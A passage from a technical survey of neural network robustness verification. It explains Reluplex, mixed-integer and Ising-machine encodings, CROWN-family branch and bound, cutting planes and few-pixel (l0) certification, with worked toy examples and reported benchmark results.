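2. The outputs f₁ and f₂ must now add up to 0.5, so Reluplex pivots and raises f₁ to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU is now violated, because its output is 0.5 while its input b₁ is still 0. Reluplex repairs it by raising b₁ to 0.5.
4. Since b₁ must equal x, Reluplex raises x to 0.5. The second neuron's input b₂ must equal −x, so it becomes −0.5.
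5. The second neuron's output f₂ is still 0, which is correct for a negative input. Every limit, equation and ReLU now holds, and x = 0.5 is a solution.

(Strictly, each equation has an extra variable for the difference between its two sides, with both limits set to 0. An equation that needs restoring is thus another variable outside its limits.)

Reluplex found this solution without deciding in advance which neurons were on. However, repairing one ReLU can break another, and the search can loop. Once Reluplex has worked on the same ReLU five times, it therefore splits the problem into two cases, b ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0, and searches each. In the worst case it splits on every neuron and solves all 2ⁿ linear programs. Katz and colleagues also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so it is unlikely that any method avoids exponential growth on every network.

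Before splitting, Reluplex tries to tighten the variables' limits, and on the earlier toy network this is enough for a proof. An adversarial example there would need f₁ + f₂ ≥ 1.5, with x between −1 and 1. Neither output can exceed 1, so each must be at least 0.5 and both neurons must be on. But the first neuron then requires x ≥ 0.5 and the second x ≤ −0.5, which is a contradiction. This proves the claim that came out "unknown" when the verifier bounded each neuron separately. On real networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter limits settled all the others. When a contradiction appears, Reluplex traces it to the split that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits is responsible, Reluplex immediately undoes the last three instead of exploring their other cases.

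### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers and 300 ReLUs in total, making it about ten times larger than any network that existing methods could verify at the time. Jia and Rinard later verified ACAS Xu by rounding its inputs.

The first experiment compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems, with a limit of four hours each. Of the four solvers for logical formulas with arithmetic, two solved two problems each and the other two solved none. Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the rest. According to its logs, it was fast when it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out whenever it could not. Reluplex solved all eight,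 in between 2 and 93 seconds. Every problem had a solution, so the experiment tested only how well the solvers found inputs, not how well they handled the harder task of proving that none exist.

Proofs took much longer. One property is that if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold (in these networks, a lower score is better). Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in a total of 110 hours, with 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four. Two other properties are that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead under certain conditions. Proving these took an average of 11 minutes per network for one and 5 minutes for the other, on 42 networks each. The longest proof on a single network took 50 hours.

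For one property, Reluplex found a counterexample after 11 hours, confirming a disagreement between the network and the original lookup table that simulations had already suggested. The search nested at most 69 splits, far fewer than the network's 300 ReLUs. Enumerating every on/off pattern of the 300 ReLUs would have meant checking about 10⁹⁰ cases.

Katz and colleagues also checked one network's local robustness around five inputs, in the weaker sense that the advisory stays the same. Running times rose steeply with the size of the perturbation set. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds when each input value could change by 0.01, 22 minutes at 0.05 and about four hours at 0.1. Wider limits on the inputs widen the limits on the neurons, which probably left more of them unstable.

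Rounding errors could also make these results wrong. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt its equations when the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues state that this precaution raises confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

### Exact accuracy on MNIST

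Nine months after Gurobi's timeouts made mixed-integer programming look unpromising for neural networks, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used the encoding above to verify much larger networks. They did this largely by putting more effort into computing the limits l and u before the main search.

Their verifier computes each neuron's limits in stages. It starts with interval arithmetic, which bounds each neuron separately, as in the first attempt on the toy network. This is fast but gives loose limits. If those limits show that the neuron is always on or always off, the verifier moves on to the next one. Otherwise it solves linear programs for the largest and smallest values that the neuron's input can take, which is slower but gives tighter limits.

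Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of removing each part of the method. They used an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and let each pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Version of the verifier | Mean time per image |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 3.5 seconds |
| Linear programs for every neuron, without interval arithmetic first | 7.8 seconds |
| Limits computed for all valid images instead of the perturbation set | 58 seconds |
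| Symmetric limits | 4,598 seconds |

The version in the last row replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. A neuron with limits of −1 and 10 would get −10 and 10, which at z = 0 raises the relaxed output from 0.9 to 5. Three earlier mixed-integer verifiers had used symmetric limits like these. Nearly all the extra time went into computing the limits, since the linear programs for each layer depend on the constraints for the layers before it.

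Using the complete method, Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine the exact adversarial accuracy of an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none, so the certified accuracy of 95.62% was exact. Previously, the share of images with adversarial examples was known only to lie between 4.11%, found by a PGD attack, and 5.82%, the best proved upper limit. Attacks missed more of the vulnerable images when the perturbation set was larger. For a network of the same design trained for ε = 0.4, PGD found adversarial examples for 39.22% of images, while the exact share was 48.98%.

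Checking the full test set took about 10 hours on eight processors. The verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at the related task of finding the smallest change that causes a chosen error, but Tjeng and colleagues took Reluplex's times from another paper rather than running it on their own computer.

The solver was this fast largely because few neurons were unstable. On average, only 121 of the classifier's 4,804 ReLUs were possibly unstable, and for more than half of the images the solver finished without exploring any cases. The number was low partly because the classifier had been trained to optimise a provable bound on the worst-case error. A network with the same architecture, trained on PGD attacks instead, had 546 possibly unstable neurons and took 136 seconds per image. The solver also ran out of time on some images for this network, so the share with adversarial examples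 is known only to be between 4.21% and 7.21%.

The largest network in the experiments had 107,496 units and classified colour photographs from CIFAR-10. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the solver reached its 20-minute limit on 0.31% of images. However, the network misclassified 73% of the unaltered test images, so the result is weak evidence about how well the solver would verify an accurate network of that size.

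Liao and colleagues show how hard exact verification can be for a network that was not trained to be verifiable. They used an MNIST classifier with only 500 ReLUs and 99% accuracy, and let each pixel change by 0.026. Attacks showed that at most 90% of images could be robust. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, the full mixed-integer encoding proved robustness for 40%, taking an average of 6,100 seconds per image. Marabou 2.0, a successor to Reluplex, proved it for 28%. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, report that better algorithms and hardware have made mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, but exact verification of a 500-ReLU network is still not routine.

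Liao and colleagues therefore keep binary variables for only a few important neurons and relax the others. The relaxation allows everything the real neurons can output and more, so any proof remains valid, but the method is no longer complete. Their verifier first runs α,β-CROWN briefly to settle the easy images. For the rest, it solves many small mixed-integer programs to tighten the bounds on one neuron after another. On six hard-to-verify networks, α,β-CROWN alone left 20% to 58% of images undecided with a limit of 2,000 seconds. The combination reduced this to 8% to 15%, with average times of 46 seconds to seven minutes per image.

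### Encodings for Ising machines

The binary variables also interest researchers who build Ising machines, which are special-purpose optical or electronic devices that search for a low-energy arrangement of many interacting two-valued elements called spins. Mathematically, the machines try to minimise a quadratic function of 0–1 variables with no separate constraints. They have a limited number of spins, so an encoding for them should use as few binary variables as possible.

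*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a logarithmic encoding. If a neuron's function consists of κ straight pieces, a simple encoding gives each piece its own binary variable, and exactly one of them must equal 1. The logarithmic encoding numbers the pieces in binary instead, so it needs only log₂ κ variables, rounded up. A function with 64 pieces needs 6 variables instead of 64. A ReLU has two pieces, so it needs one variable, the same number as in the standard encoding that Tjeng and colleagues used. Li and colleagues report that their method halves the binary variables for an MNIST network with 96 ReLUs, from 192 to 96, but they compare it with an encoding that uses two per neuron. Their method saves no variables over the standard encoding for ReLU networks and helps only for functions with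 more pieces.

Li and colleagues built and solved mixed-integer models of that MNIST network. For a network with 24 ReLUs that detects forged banknotes from four measurements, they used Gurobi, running on a conventional computer, to propose activation patterns, and a linear program to check whether any allowed input produces each pattern. If none does, the verifier searches for a small group of neurons whose settings contradict each other and excludes every pattern with that conflict. With four inputs, a group of at most five neurons in one layer is always enough to show a conflict, once the settings of the earlier layers are given. At the largest perturbation size, this method took an average of 1.4 seconds per sample, compared with 20.6 seconds for a standard way of excluding patterns. All 600 checks, on 100 samples at six perturbation sizes, ended in a proof or an adversarial example.

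A physical Ising machine did solve a smaller problem, verifying a shallow network that classifies irises from measurements of their flowers. This experiment used the simple encoding, not the logarithmic one. The machine has no continuous variables, so the encoding also had to represent the network's inputs and neuron values as binary digits and replace each constraint with a penalty for violating it. As a result, even this small network needed an average of 198 to 338 spins, depending on the perturbation size. The machine found the same number of vulnerable samples as Gurobi at all six sizes. It took 2.5 to 12 milliseconds, while Gurobi solved the original mixed-integer problem in 0.3 to 0.5 milliseconds.

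Agreement on these samples does not make the machine a complete verifier. Li and colleagues point out that the binary version is equivalent to the original problem only if its digits can represent an optimal solution exactly, the penalties are large enough and the machine finds the true minimum. An Ising machine returns a low-energy arrangement without proving that no lower one exists, so failing to find an adversarial example is no stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack.

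Networks whose weights and neuron values are all −1 or 1 suit such hardware better because they have fewer continuous values to convert. In *Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, Singh, Saeedi and Zhang (2026) ran verification problems for such networks on a D-Wave quantum annealer and on Fujitsu's Digital Annealer. The Fujitsu machine, in which every spin can interact with every other, was more accurate and more efficient than the sparsely connected D-Wave device.

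## Splitting the problem and bounding each part

A mixed-integer solver starts from a relaxed problem and fixes neurons as on or off only when the relaxed answer is not good enough. The strongest current verifiers follow the same plan, called branch and bound. Their main change is to replace the linear program at each step with a cheaper calculation that a graphics processor (GPU) can run for thousands of cases at once. The algorithm, much as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* sets it out, is:

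1. Start a list with one case, the whole perturbation set.
2. Attack the network. If the attack finds an adversarial example, stop, because the claim is false.
3. Take a case off the list and compute a lower bound on the margin over that case.
4. If the bound is positive, the case is proved and needs no further work.
5. Otherwise, split the case into two smaller ones and add both to the list.
6. Return to step 2. When the list is empty, the claim is proved.

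The algorithm is sound as long as every bound in step 3 is valid. Its speed depends on how tight the bounds are and how long each takes to compute. Looser bounds require more splitting, but the algorithm can still finish sooner if they are fast enough to compute.

### Interval bounds

The cheapest method computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron computes z = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ, and each of its inputs hᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The smallest possible z uses the lower limit wherever the weight is positive and the upper limit wherever it is negative:

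$$z \;\ge\; b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i\, l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i\, u_i .$$

Swapping l and u gives the upper limit. The ReLU then turns any negative limit into zero, and the results become the input limits for the next layer.

In the two-neuron example from the previous section, x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the neurons receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the margin is 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron outputs at most 2 and the margin is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. The true minimum is 0.5. The bound is loose because the intervals don't include which input produces each value, so the calculation combines maximum outputs that occur only at different inputs, (1, 1) for neuron 1 and (1, −1) for neuron 2.

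### Linear bounds

CROWN, the method behind many current verifiers, keeps that record by bounding each neuron with linear functions instead of constants. For an unstable neuron with limits l and u, CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

The upper line comes from the mixed-integer relaxation and meets the ReLU at z = l and z = u. The lower line passes through the origin and stays at or below the ReLU for any slope α from 0 to 1.

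With limits of −2 and 2, the upper line is 0.5z + 1. Both neurons reduce the margin, so a lower bound on the margin needs their upper lines:

$$\text{margin} \;\ge\; 2.5 - (0.5z_1 + 1) - (0.5z_2 + 1) \;=\; 0.5 - x_1 \;\ge\; -0.5 .$$

This is better than −1.5 because x₂ cancels, but it still does not prove the claim. On the earlier toy network, with neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), the two upper lines are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Adding them cancels x completely and leaves 1, so the margin is at least 0.5. Linear bounds therefore immediately prove a claim that intervals left "unknown".

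In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the margin. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, then replaces each output with a line in that neuron's input z. It uses the upper line where the weight is negative and the lower line where it is positive. Each z is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN substitutes that sum and repeats until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function a·x + c that never exceeds the margin. Over a box that extends ε in each direction from x₀, its minimum is

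$$a \cdot x_0 + c - \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i| .$$

The limits l and u come from the same procedure, with each hidden neuron in turn playing the part of the margin.

### Splitting neurons

Since −0.5 is not enough, branch and bound splits the example on the sign of z₁. In each half, neuron 1 is linear, so it needs no relaxation.

| Case | Linear lower bound on the margin | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|
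| Whole square | 0.5 − x₁ | −0.5 |
| z₁ ≤ 0 | 1.5 − 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5, proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | −0.5, split on z₂ |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5, proved |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5, proved |

The final proof has three cases, while checking each activation pattern separately took four. It has one fewer because the verifier proved the case z₁ ≤ 0 without splitting on whether neuron 2 was on. In a larger network with 100 unstable neurons, proving one case after 10 splits can cover up to 2⁹⁰ patterns.

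### Splitting inputs instead

A verifier can also divide the perturbation set directly. In the example, cutting the square into three strips works as well as splitting neurons. When the verifier recomputes the linear bounds for each strip, the margin is at least 1.17 for x₁ between −1 and 0, 0.7 between 0 and 0.5, and 0.1 between 0.5 and 1. A narrower strip tightens the limits l and u, which brings the upper line closer to the ReLU.

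As with a grid, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Verifiers therefore usually split inputs when checking small controllers and split neurons when checking image classifiers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, bounds tens of thousands of input boxes at once on a GPU.

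A verifier that splits neurons also needs a rule for choosing which one to split next. BaBSR, a widely used rule, quickly estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching takes the few best candidates from that ranking, computes the bounds that splitting each one would give, and picks the best. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared the two rules in the same verifier on a CIFAR-10 network. Filtered smart branching reduced the average number of cases per problem from about 510,000 to 208,000, and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds.

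### Adjustable slopes: α-CROWN

CROWN sets the lower slopes α by a fixed rule. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead adjusts them by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving every slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time and still be sound.

The slopes matter where a neuron's output increases the margin. Suppose the margin in the two-neuron example were 0.5 + ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), which is at least 0.5. Setting both slopes to 1 gives the linear bound 0.5 + z₁ + z₂ = 0.5 + 2x₁, which falls to −1.5. Setting both to 0 gives a bound of 0.5, which proves the claim.

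In a deep network, adjusting the slopes can also tighten the limits l and u of later neurons. A linear program treats these limits as fixed, so α-CROWN can produce a tighter bound than an exactly solved linear program.

Xu and colleagues report that their verifier was about 10, 4 and 20 times faster than the best verifier based on linear programs on three CIFAR-10 networks. The speedup came from bounds that took less time to compute. On the deepest network, their verifier examined about seven times as many cases but averaged 82 seconds per problem, compared with 1,846 for the linear-programming verifier.

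### Remembering the splits: β-CROWN

When a verifier splits neuron 1 and takes the "on" case, CROWN replaces ReLU(z₁) with z₁ but does not enforce z₁ ≥ 0. Suppose a verifier with poorly chosen slopes has split both neurons in the earlier variant with margin 0.5 + ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). If both are on, the margin is 0.5 + 2x₁. CROWN minimises this over the whole square and gets −1.5, at x₁ = −1, although z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 together require x₁ ≥ 0. The verifier cannot improve this bound by splitting further, because no neurons remain to be split.

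Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with CROWN-style bounds is incomplete because these bounds do not account for the conditions added by splitting. When their verifier can make no further progress, it calls a linear-programming solver, which does account for them.

Wang and colleagues found a way to include the conditions in the linear bound itself. For each neuron split to "on", β-CROWN subtracts βz from the bound, where β is an adjustable number that is at least zero. Inside the case z is never negative, so the subtraction can only lower the function there, and its minimum over the whole square is still a valid bound for the case. (For a neuron split to "off", β-CROWN adds βz instead.) In the variant, setting both multipliers to 1 gives

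$$0.5 + z_1 + z_2 - z_1 - z_2 \;=\; 0.5 ,$$

and the case is proved. The multipliers are Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool in optimisation for moving a condition into the function being minimised.

The verifier adjusts α and β together by gradient ascent. If a case contains no inputs because its splits contradict each other, the multipliers can raise the bound without limit, and the verifier can detect this. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that β-CROWN also avoids solving a linear program for every case, so a GPU can bound thousands of cases together as large matrix multiplications.

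### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Before splitting, no choice of slopes can improve the bound of −0.5 in the original two-neuron example, because that bound uses only the upper lines. Solving the relaxed problem exactly with linear programming also gives −0.5. At the input (1, 0), both z₁ and z₂ equal 1, and the relaxation allows each neuron to output 1.5 instead of 1. Each output is allowed when its neuron is considered alone, but no input in the permitted region makes the two outputs add up to 3.

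Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this limit applies to a large family of verifiers. They described the existing methods based on linear programs and bound propagation in one framework and proved that none can beat the tightest relaxation that treats each neuron separately. The same limit applies to verifiers that use the dual form of the problem.

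To find out whether the limit matters in practice, researchers computed the best possible relaxation for several networks, solving linear programs to bound every neuron. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. For one MNIST network trained on PGD attacks, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, a fast relaxed method left 71.3% of test images unproved, the best possible relaxation left 61.6%, and a mixed-integer solver with a one-hour time limit left 34.4%. At least 27% of the images were therefore robust, but no method in the family could prove it. The gap was much smaller on a network trained with the relaxation itself, where the best relaxation left 17.2% unproved and the exact figure was 14.5%.

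α-CROWN's advantage over linear programs does not contradict this result. The linear programs that it beat used loose limits from a cheaper method, whereas Salman and colleagues also optimised the limits.

Splitting gets past the barrier by making the relaxation exact one neuron at a time. Adding constraints that the separate relaxations miss can also get past it. If h₁ and h₂ are the two neurons' outputs, then h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, because x₁ ≤ 1. Adding these gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, which proves the claim without splitting.

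Multi-neuron relaxations use constraints on groups of neurons, such as h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a relaxation that gets past the barrier while still handling one neuron at a time. It uses the neuron's individual inputs instead of only their weighted sum z, so it can produce constraints like h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂.

Tighter relaxations take longer to compute, and Wang and colleagues found that many splits with quickly computed bounds usually worked better. On a small convolutional MNIST network, CROWN without splitting proved 15.8% of images robust. PRIMA, the strongest multi-neuron method they tested, proved 59.8% in an average of 42 seconds per image. β-CROWN with splitting proved 72.7% in 7 seconds, close to the 73.2% of images on which a PGD attack failed. On another MNIST network, they compared β-CROWN with published results for a semidefinite relaxation,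 which is tighter but much slower to compute. The semidefinite method proved 43.4% of images robust and took over 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN proved 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds.

### Cutting planes

The constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 is a cutting plane, or cut. It excludes some outputs that the relaxation allows, such as 1.5 from both neurons, but none that the network can produce. Mixed-integer solvers depend heavily on cuts. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that these solvers sometimes needed little or no splitting to settle problems on which specialised GPU verifiers ran out of time.

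GCP-CROWN extends β-CROWN to accept any linear constraint on the neurons' inputs, outputs and on/off variables, even one that involves several layers. Each constraint gets its own multiplier, as each split does in β-CROWN. To find these constraints, called cuts, the verifier runs a commercial mixed-integer solver on the CPU with the solver's own splitting turned off. Meanwhile, the GPU keeps splitting cases and adds new cuts as they arrive, so it does not have to wait for the solver.

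Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on 100 problems for one CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour per problem. Each problem covered only whether the network could be made to choose one particular wrong class.

| Method of bounding | Mean time | Mean number of cases | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs (BaBSR) | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| α-CROWN | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |
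| GCP-CROWN | 4 s | 2,581 | 0% |

Some of these times come from earlier papers, which used other computers. The averages also count every timeout as a full hour. β-CROWN's three timeouts account for 108 seconds of its 118-second average, and it averaged about 10 seconds on the problems it solved. The cuts helped mainly by letting the verifier finish the three hardest problems.

BICCOS, the method in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), obtains cuts from cases that the verifier has already proved. Suppose the verifier has proved the case where neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off. With a = 1 for "on" and a = 0 for "off", the constraint

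$$a_1 + a_2 - a_3 \le 1$$

excludes exactly that combination. Unlike an ordinary cut, it removes behaviour that the network can produce, but only behaviour already known to be safe. Every other case on the list differs from this one in at least one neuron, so the cut helps them only if it can be shortened. If the proof never needed neuron 3, for instance, a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1 also holds for any adversarial example, and it may rule out parts of other cases.

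### Clipping away what is already proved

A bound that fails to prove a whole case often proves part of it. In the two-neuron example, the first linear bound was 0.5 − x₁, which is positive wherever x₁ is below 0.5, so only inputs with x₁ between 0.5 and 1 still need checking. On that smaller box, z₁ and z₂ lie between −0.5 and 2, and the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4. The margin is then at least 1.7 − 1.6x₁ ≥ 0.1, so the second round of bounding proves the claim without any splits.

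*Clip-and-Verify* applies this idea throughout the search. It also clips with the conditions from neuron splits, using linear bounds to convert them into conditions on the inputs. Its "relaxed clipping" shrinks the input box, as in the example, and then updates every neuron's limits by evaluating stored linear bounds on the smaller box. For one network, this took 0.3 seconds per case, while propagating the bounds again from scratch took 10 seconds. "Complete clipping" applies the conditions directly to the limits of selected neurons, which makes those limits tighter but takes more computation.

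Reducing the number of cases did not always reduce the time proportionally. Complete clipping made its largest reduction, 96%, on a set of stability problems for neural controllers, cutting the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million. The total time fell by only 27%, from 115 to 84 seconds. On another set, complete clipping halved the number of cases but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, while relaxed clipping reduced the time to about 1,170 seconds. The benefit was clearer on harder problems. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN failed to prove the stability of a simulated drone controller within three days. With complete clipping, it succeeded in 22 hours, after more than a billion cases.

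In the same experiments, β-CROWN proved 20 of the 30 problems in a CIFAR-10 image-classification benchmark, of which at most 29 could be provable. Adding BICCOS cuts raised this to 25, and then adding clipping raised it to 27. The gains were smaller on a larger CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks, where β-CROWN alone proved 47% of images robust and the full combination proved 51.5%. Attacks had failed on 65% of images, so about one image in seven was neither successfully attacked nor proved robust.

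### Learning from contradictions: NeuralSAT

According to Ladner and colleagues, NeuralSAT combines bounds on the network with conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from programs that solve large logical formulas. It treats "neuron 1 is on" as a statement that may be true or false, and looks for a combination of such statements compatible with an adversarial example. When the bounds show that a combination is impossible, the solver records a rule, called a clause, that excludes it from the rest of the search.

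On the two-neuron example, such a solver might first assume that neuron 1 is off. The linear bound of 0.5 rules out an adversarial example, so the solver records the clause "neuron 1 is on". It next assumes that neuron 2 is on, gets another positive bound and records "neuron 1 is off or neuron 2 is off". Together, the two clauses imply that neuron 2 is off. The bound for this last case is also positive, which proves the claim.

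The solver checked the same three cases as branch and bound, but it derived the last one from its clauses instead of choosing it. In a large network, one short clause can rule out combinations in many distant parts of the search. BICCOS cuts serve a similar purpose and also tighten the numerical bounds.

### Following the whole set through the network

Reachability methods describe the entire perturbation set geometrically, propagate it through the network layer by layer, and check whether the resulting set of outputs contains a wrong answer. They differ mainly in the shapes they use.

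A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. In the example, the possible pairs (z₁, z₂) are x₁ · (1, 1) + x₂ · (1, −1), which form a diamond with half the area of the square that interval bounds would give. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, but an unstable ReLU does not, so the verifier encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and adds a new coefficient for the position between them. In the example, the lines are 0.5z and 0.5z + 1, and the lower bound on the margin is again −0.5. Salman and colleagues point out that CROWN can give tighter bounds than zonotopes because its lower line does not have to be parallel to the upper one.

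A star set also allows linear inequalities between the coefficients, so it can represent any bounded shape with flat sides and no dents. This lets the verifier handle ReLU exactly. It cuts the star where z = 0, keeps the positive part as it is and sets the neuron's output to zero in the other part. Two cuts in the example produce four stars, one for each of the four triangles in the previous section. Exact reachability can therefore double the number of stars at every unstable neuron, the same growth as in branch and bound, but it can describe the complete set of adversarial inputs, while an attack returns one. When the exact method is too slow, the verifier can keep a single star and relax the ReLU instead.

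Current tools combine these approaches. NNV, a star-set verifier from Vanderbilt University, first searches for adversarial examples by simulation, then tries coarse relaxations, and computes exact stars only if those fail. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes and also split inputs and neurons. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second in the 2026 competition. It combines adjustable slopes, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming with its own GPU-based branch and bound.

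## Proving robustness to changes in a few pixels or words

A verifier that bounds a network over a region has no good region to start from when at most k pixels may take any value (the ℓ0 set). Any pixel might be among the k that change, so the smallest box around this set contains every possible image. As Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) point out in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, a proof over that box is bound to fail, because no useful classifier gives every image the same answer.

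However, the ℓ0 set is a union of small boxes. Each box lets k chosen pixels range from black to white and holds all the others at their original values, so any of the verifiers above can check it. A chosen pixel may keep its original value, so the boxes for exactly k pixels also cover changes to fewer pixels. A 28 × 28 image has one box for each choice of k pixels out of 784. If the verifier needs one millisecond per box, checking them one at a time takes as many milliseconds as there are boxes.

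| Pixels that may change | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 306,936 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | about 80 million | 22 hours |
| 4 | about 15.6 billion | 6 months |
| 5 | about 2.4 × 10¹² | 77 years |

This is a big improvement on running the model on every changed image, but it still becomes impractical after two or three pixels.

### Covering many pixel sets with one proof

A classifier that stays correct however pixels 1, 2 and 3 change also stays correct when only 1 and 2 change. One proof about a larger set of pixels can therefore replace many proofs about smaller ones. A covering design is a collection of larger sets, called blocks, chosen so that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one block. If the verifier proves for every block that the classifier stays correct however the pixels in that block change, then the classifier is robust to changes in any k pixels.

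Take an image with seven pixels, each originally 0 and able to rise to 1, and a classifier with the margin

$$5 - x_1 - x_2 - 2x_3 - x_4 - 2x_5 - 2x_6 - x_7 .$$

At most two pixels may change, which gives 21 pairs. Seven blocks of three are enough to cover them:

$$\{1,2,3\},\ \{1,4,5\},\ \{1,6,7\},\ \{2,4,6\},\ \{2,5,7\},\ \{3,4,7\},\ \{3,5,6\}.$$

Each pixel appears in three blocks, with two different pixels each time, so it shares a block with each of the other six. In the first six blocks, one pixel has weight 2 and two have weight 1, so the margin is at least 5 − 4 = 1. In the last block, the margin can fall to 5 − 6 = −1. This does not refute the claim, because reaching −1 requires changing all three pixels. The verifier splits the block into its three pairs, finds a margin of at least 1 for each, and finishes after checking 10 boxes instead of 21.

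Larger blocks leave fewer boxes to check. A block of 50 pixels contains about 2.1 million sets of five, so blocks of that size could in principle replace the 2.4 trillion boxes in the table with as few as 1.15 million. Real coverings need more because their blocks overlap. Robustness is also harder to prove for larger blocks because more pixels can change at once.

Calzone, which Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, was the first sound and complete verifier for ℓ0 sets. It uses sampling to choose how many pixels to verify together in a block. It runs a box verifier on random pixel sets of various sizes, records the success rate and running time, and computes which block sizes should give the shortest total time. When a block fails, Calzone covers it with smaller blocks, and it passes any failed block of only k pixels to a mixed-integer solver, which gives an exact answer.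 With up to five changed pixels, Calzone usually finished within minutes, though the hardest cases took hours. A mixed-integer encoding of the whole problem was impractical even at three pixels.

Its successor CoVerD, the verifier in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, allows blocks of different sizes in a covering. Such coverings are easy to obtain from regular ones. For example, deleting pixel 7 from the list above leaves a valid covering of the other six pixels, with four blocks of three and three blocks of two. CoVerD chooses among candidate coverings by predicting how their block sizes are distributed.

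### Bounding the whole set at once

Linear bounds can use the limit on changed pixels directly. A linear function reaches its minimum over a box when every pixel moves in its worst direction. Over the ℓ0 set, only k pixels can move, so the minimum subtracts only the k largest decreases. In the toy example, the box around all seven pixels gives a lower bound of 5 − 10 = −5, while subtracting only the two largest decreases gives 5 − 2 − 2 = 1, which proves the claim without any covering.

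Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended earlier versions of this bound to colour images, where changing one pixel changes three numbers, and found the convex hull of the ℓ0 set (the smallest region without dents that contains it). If each pixel's change is measured as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction, the hull is the set of images whose fractions are each at most 1 and add up to at most k. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its hull, so the k largest decreases give the exact minimum over both.

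Dropping the condition that each fraction is at most 1 barely changes the volume when there are many pixels, but it can make the bound much looser. Suppose three pixels can lower a neuron's input by 1.4, 3 and 11.55, and two of them may change. The largest possible decrease is 3 + 11.55 = 14.55. Without the condition, the whole allowance of 2 can go to the third pixel, which gives a bound of 2 × 11.55 = 23.1. This is looser than the bound of 15.95 from the plain box, where all three pixels may change.

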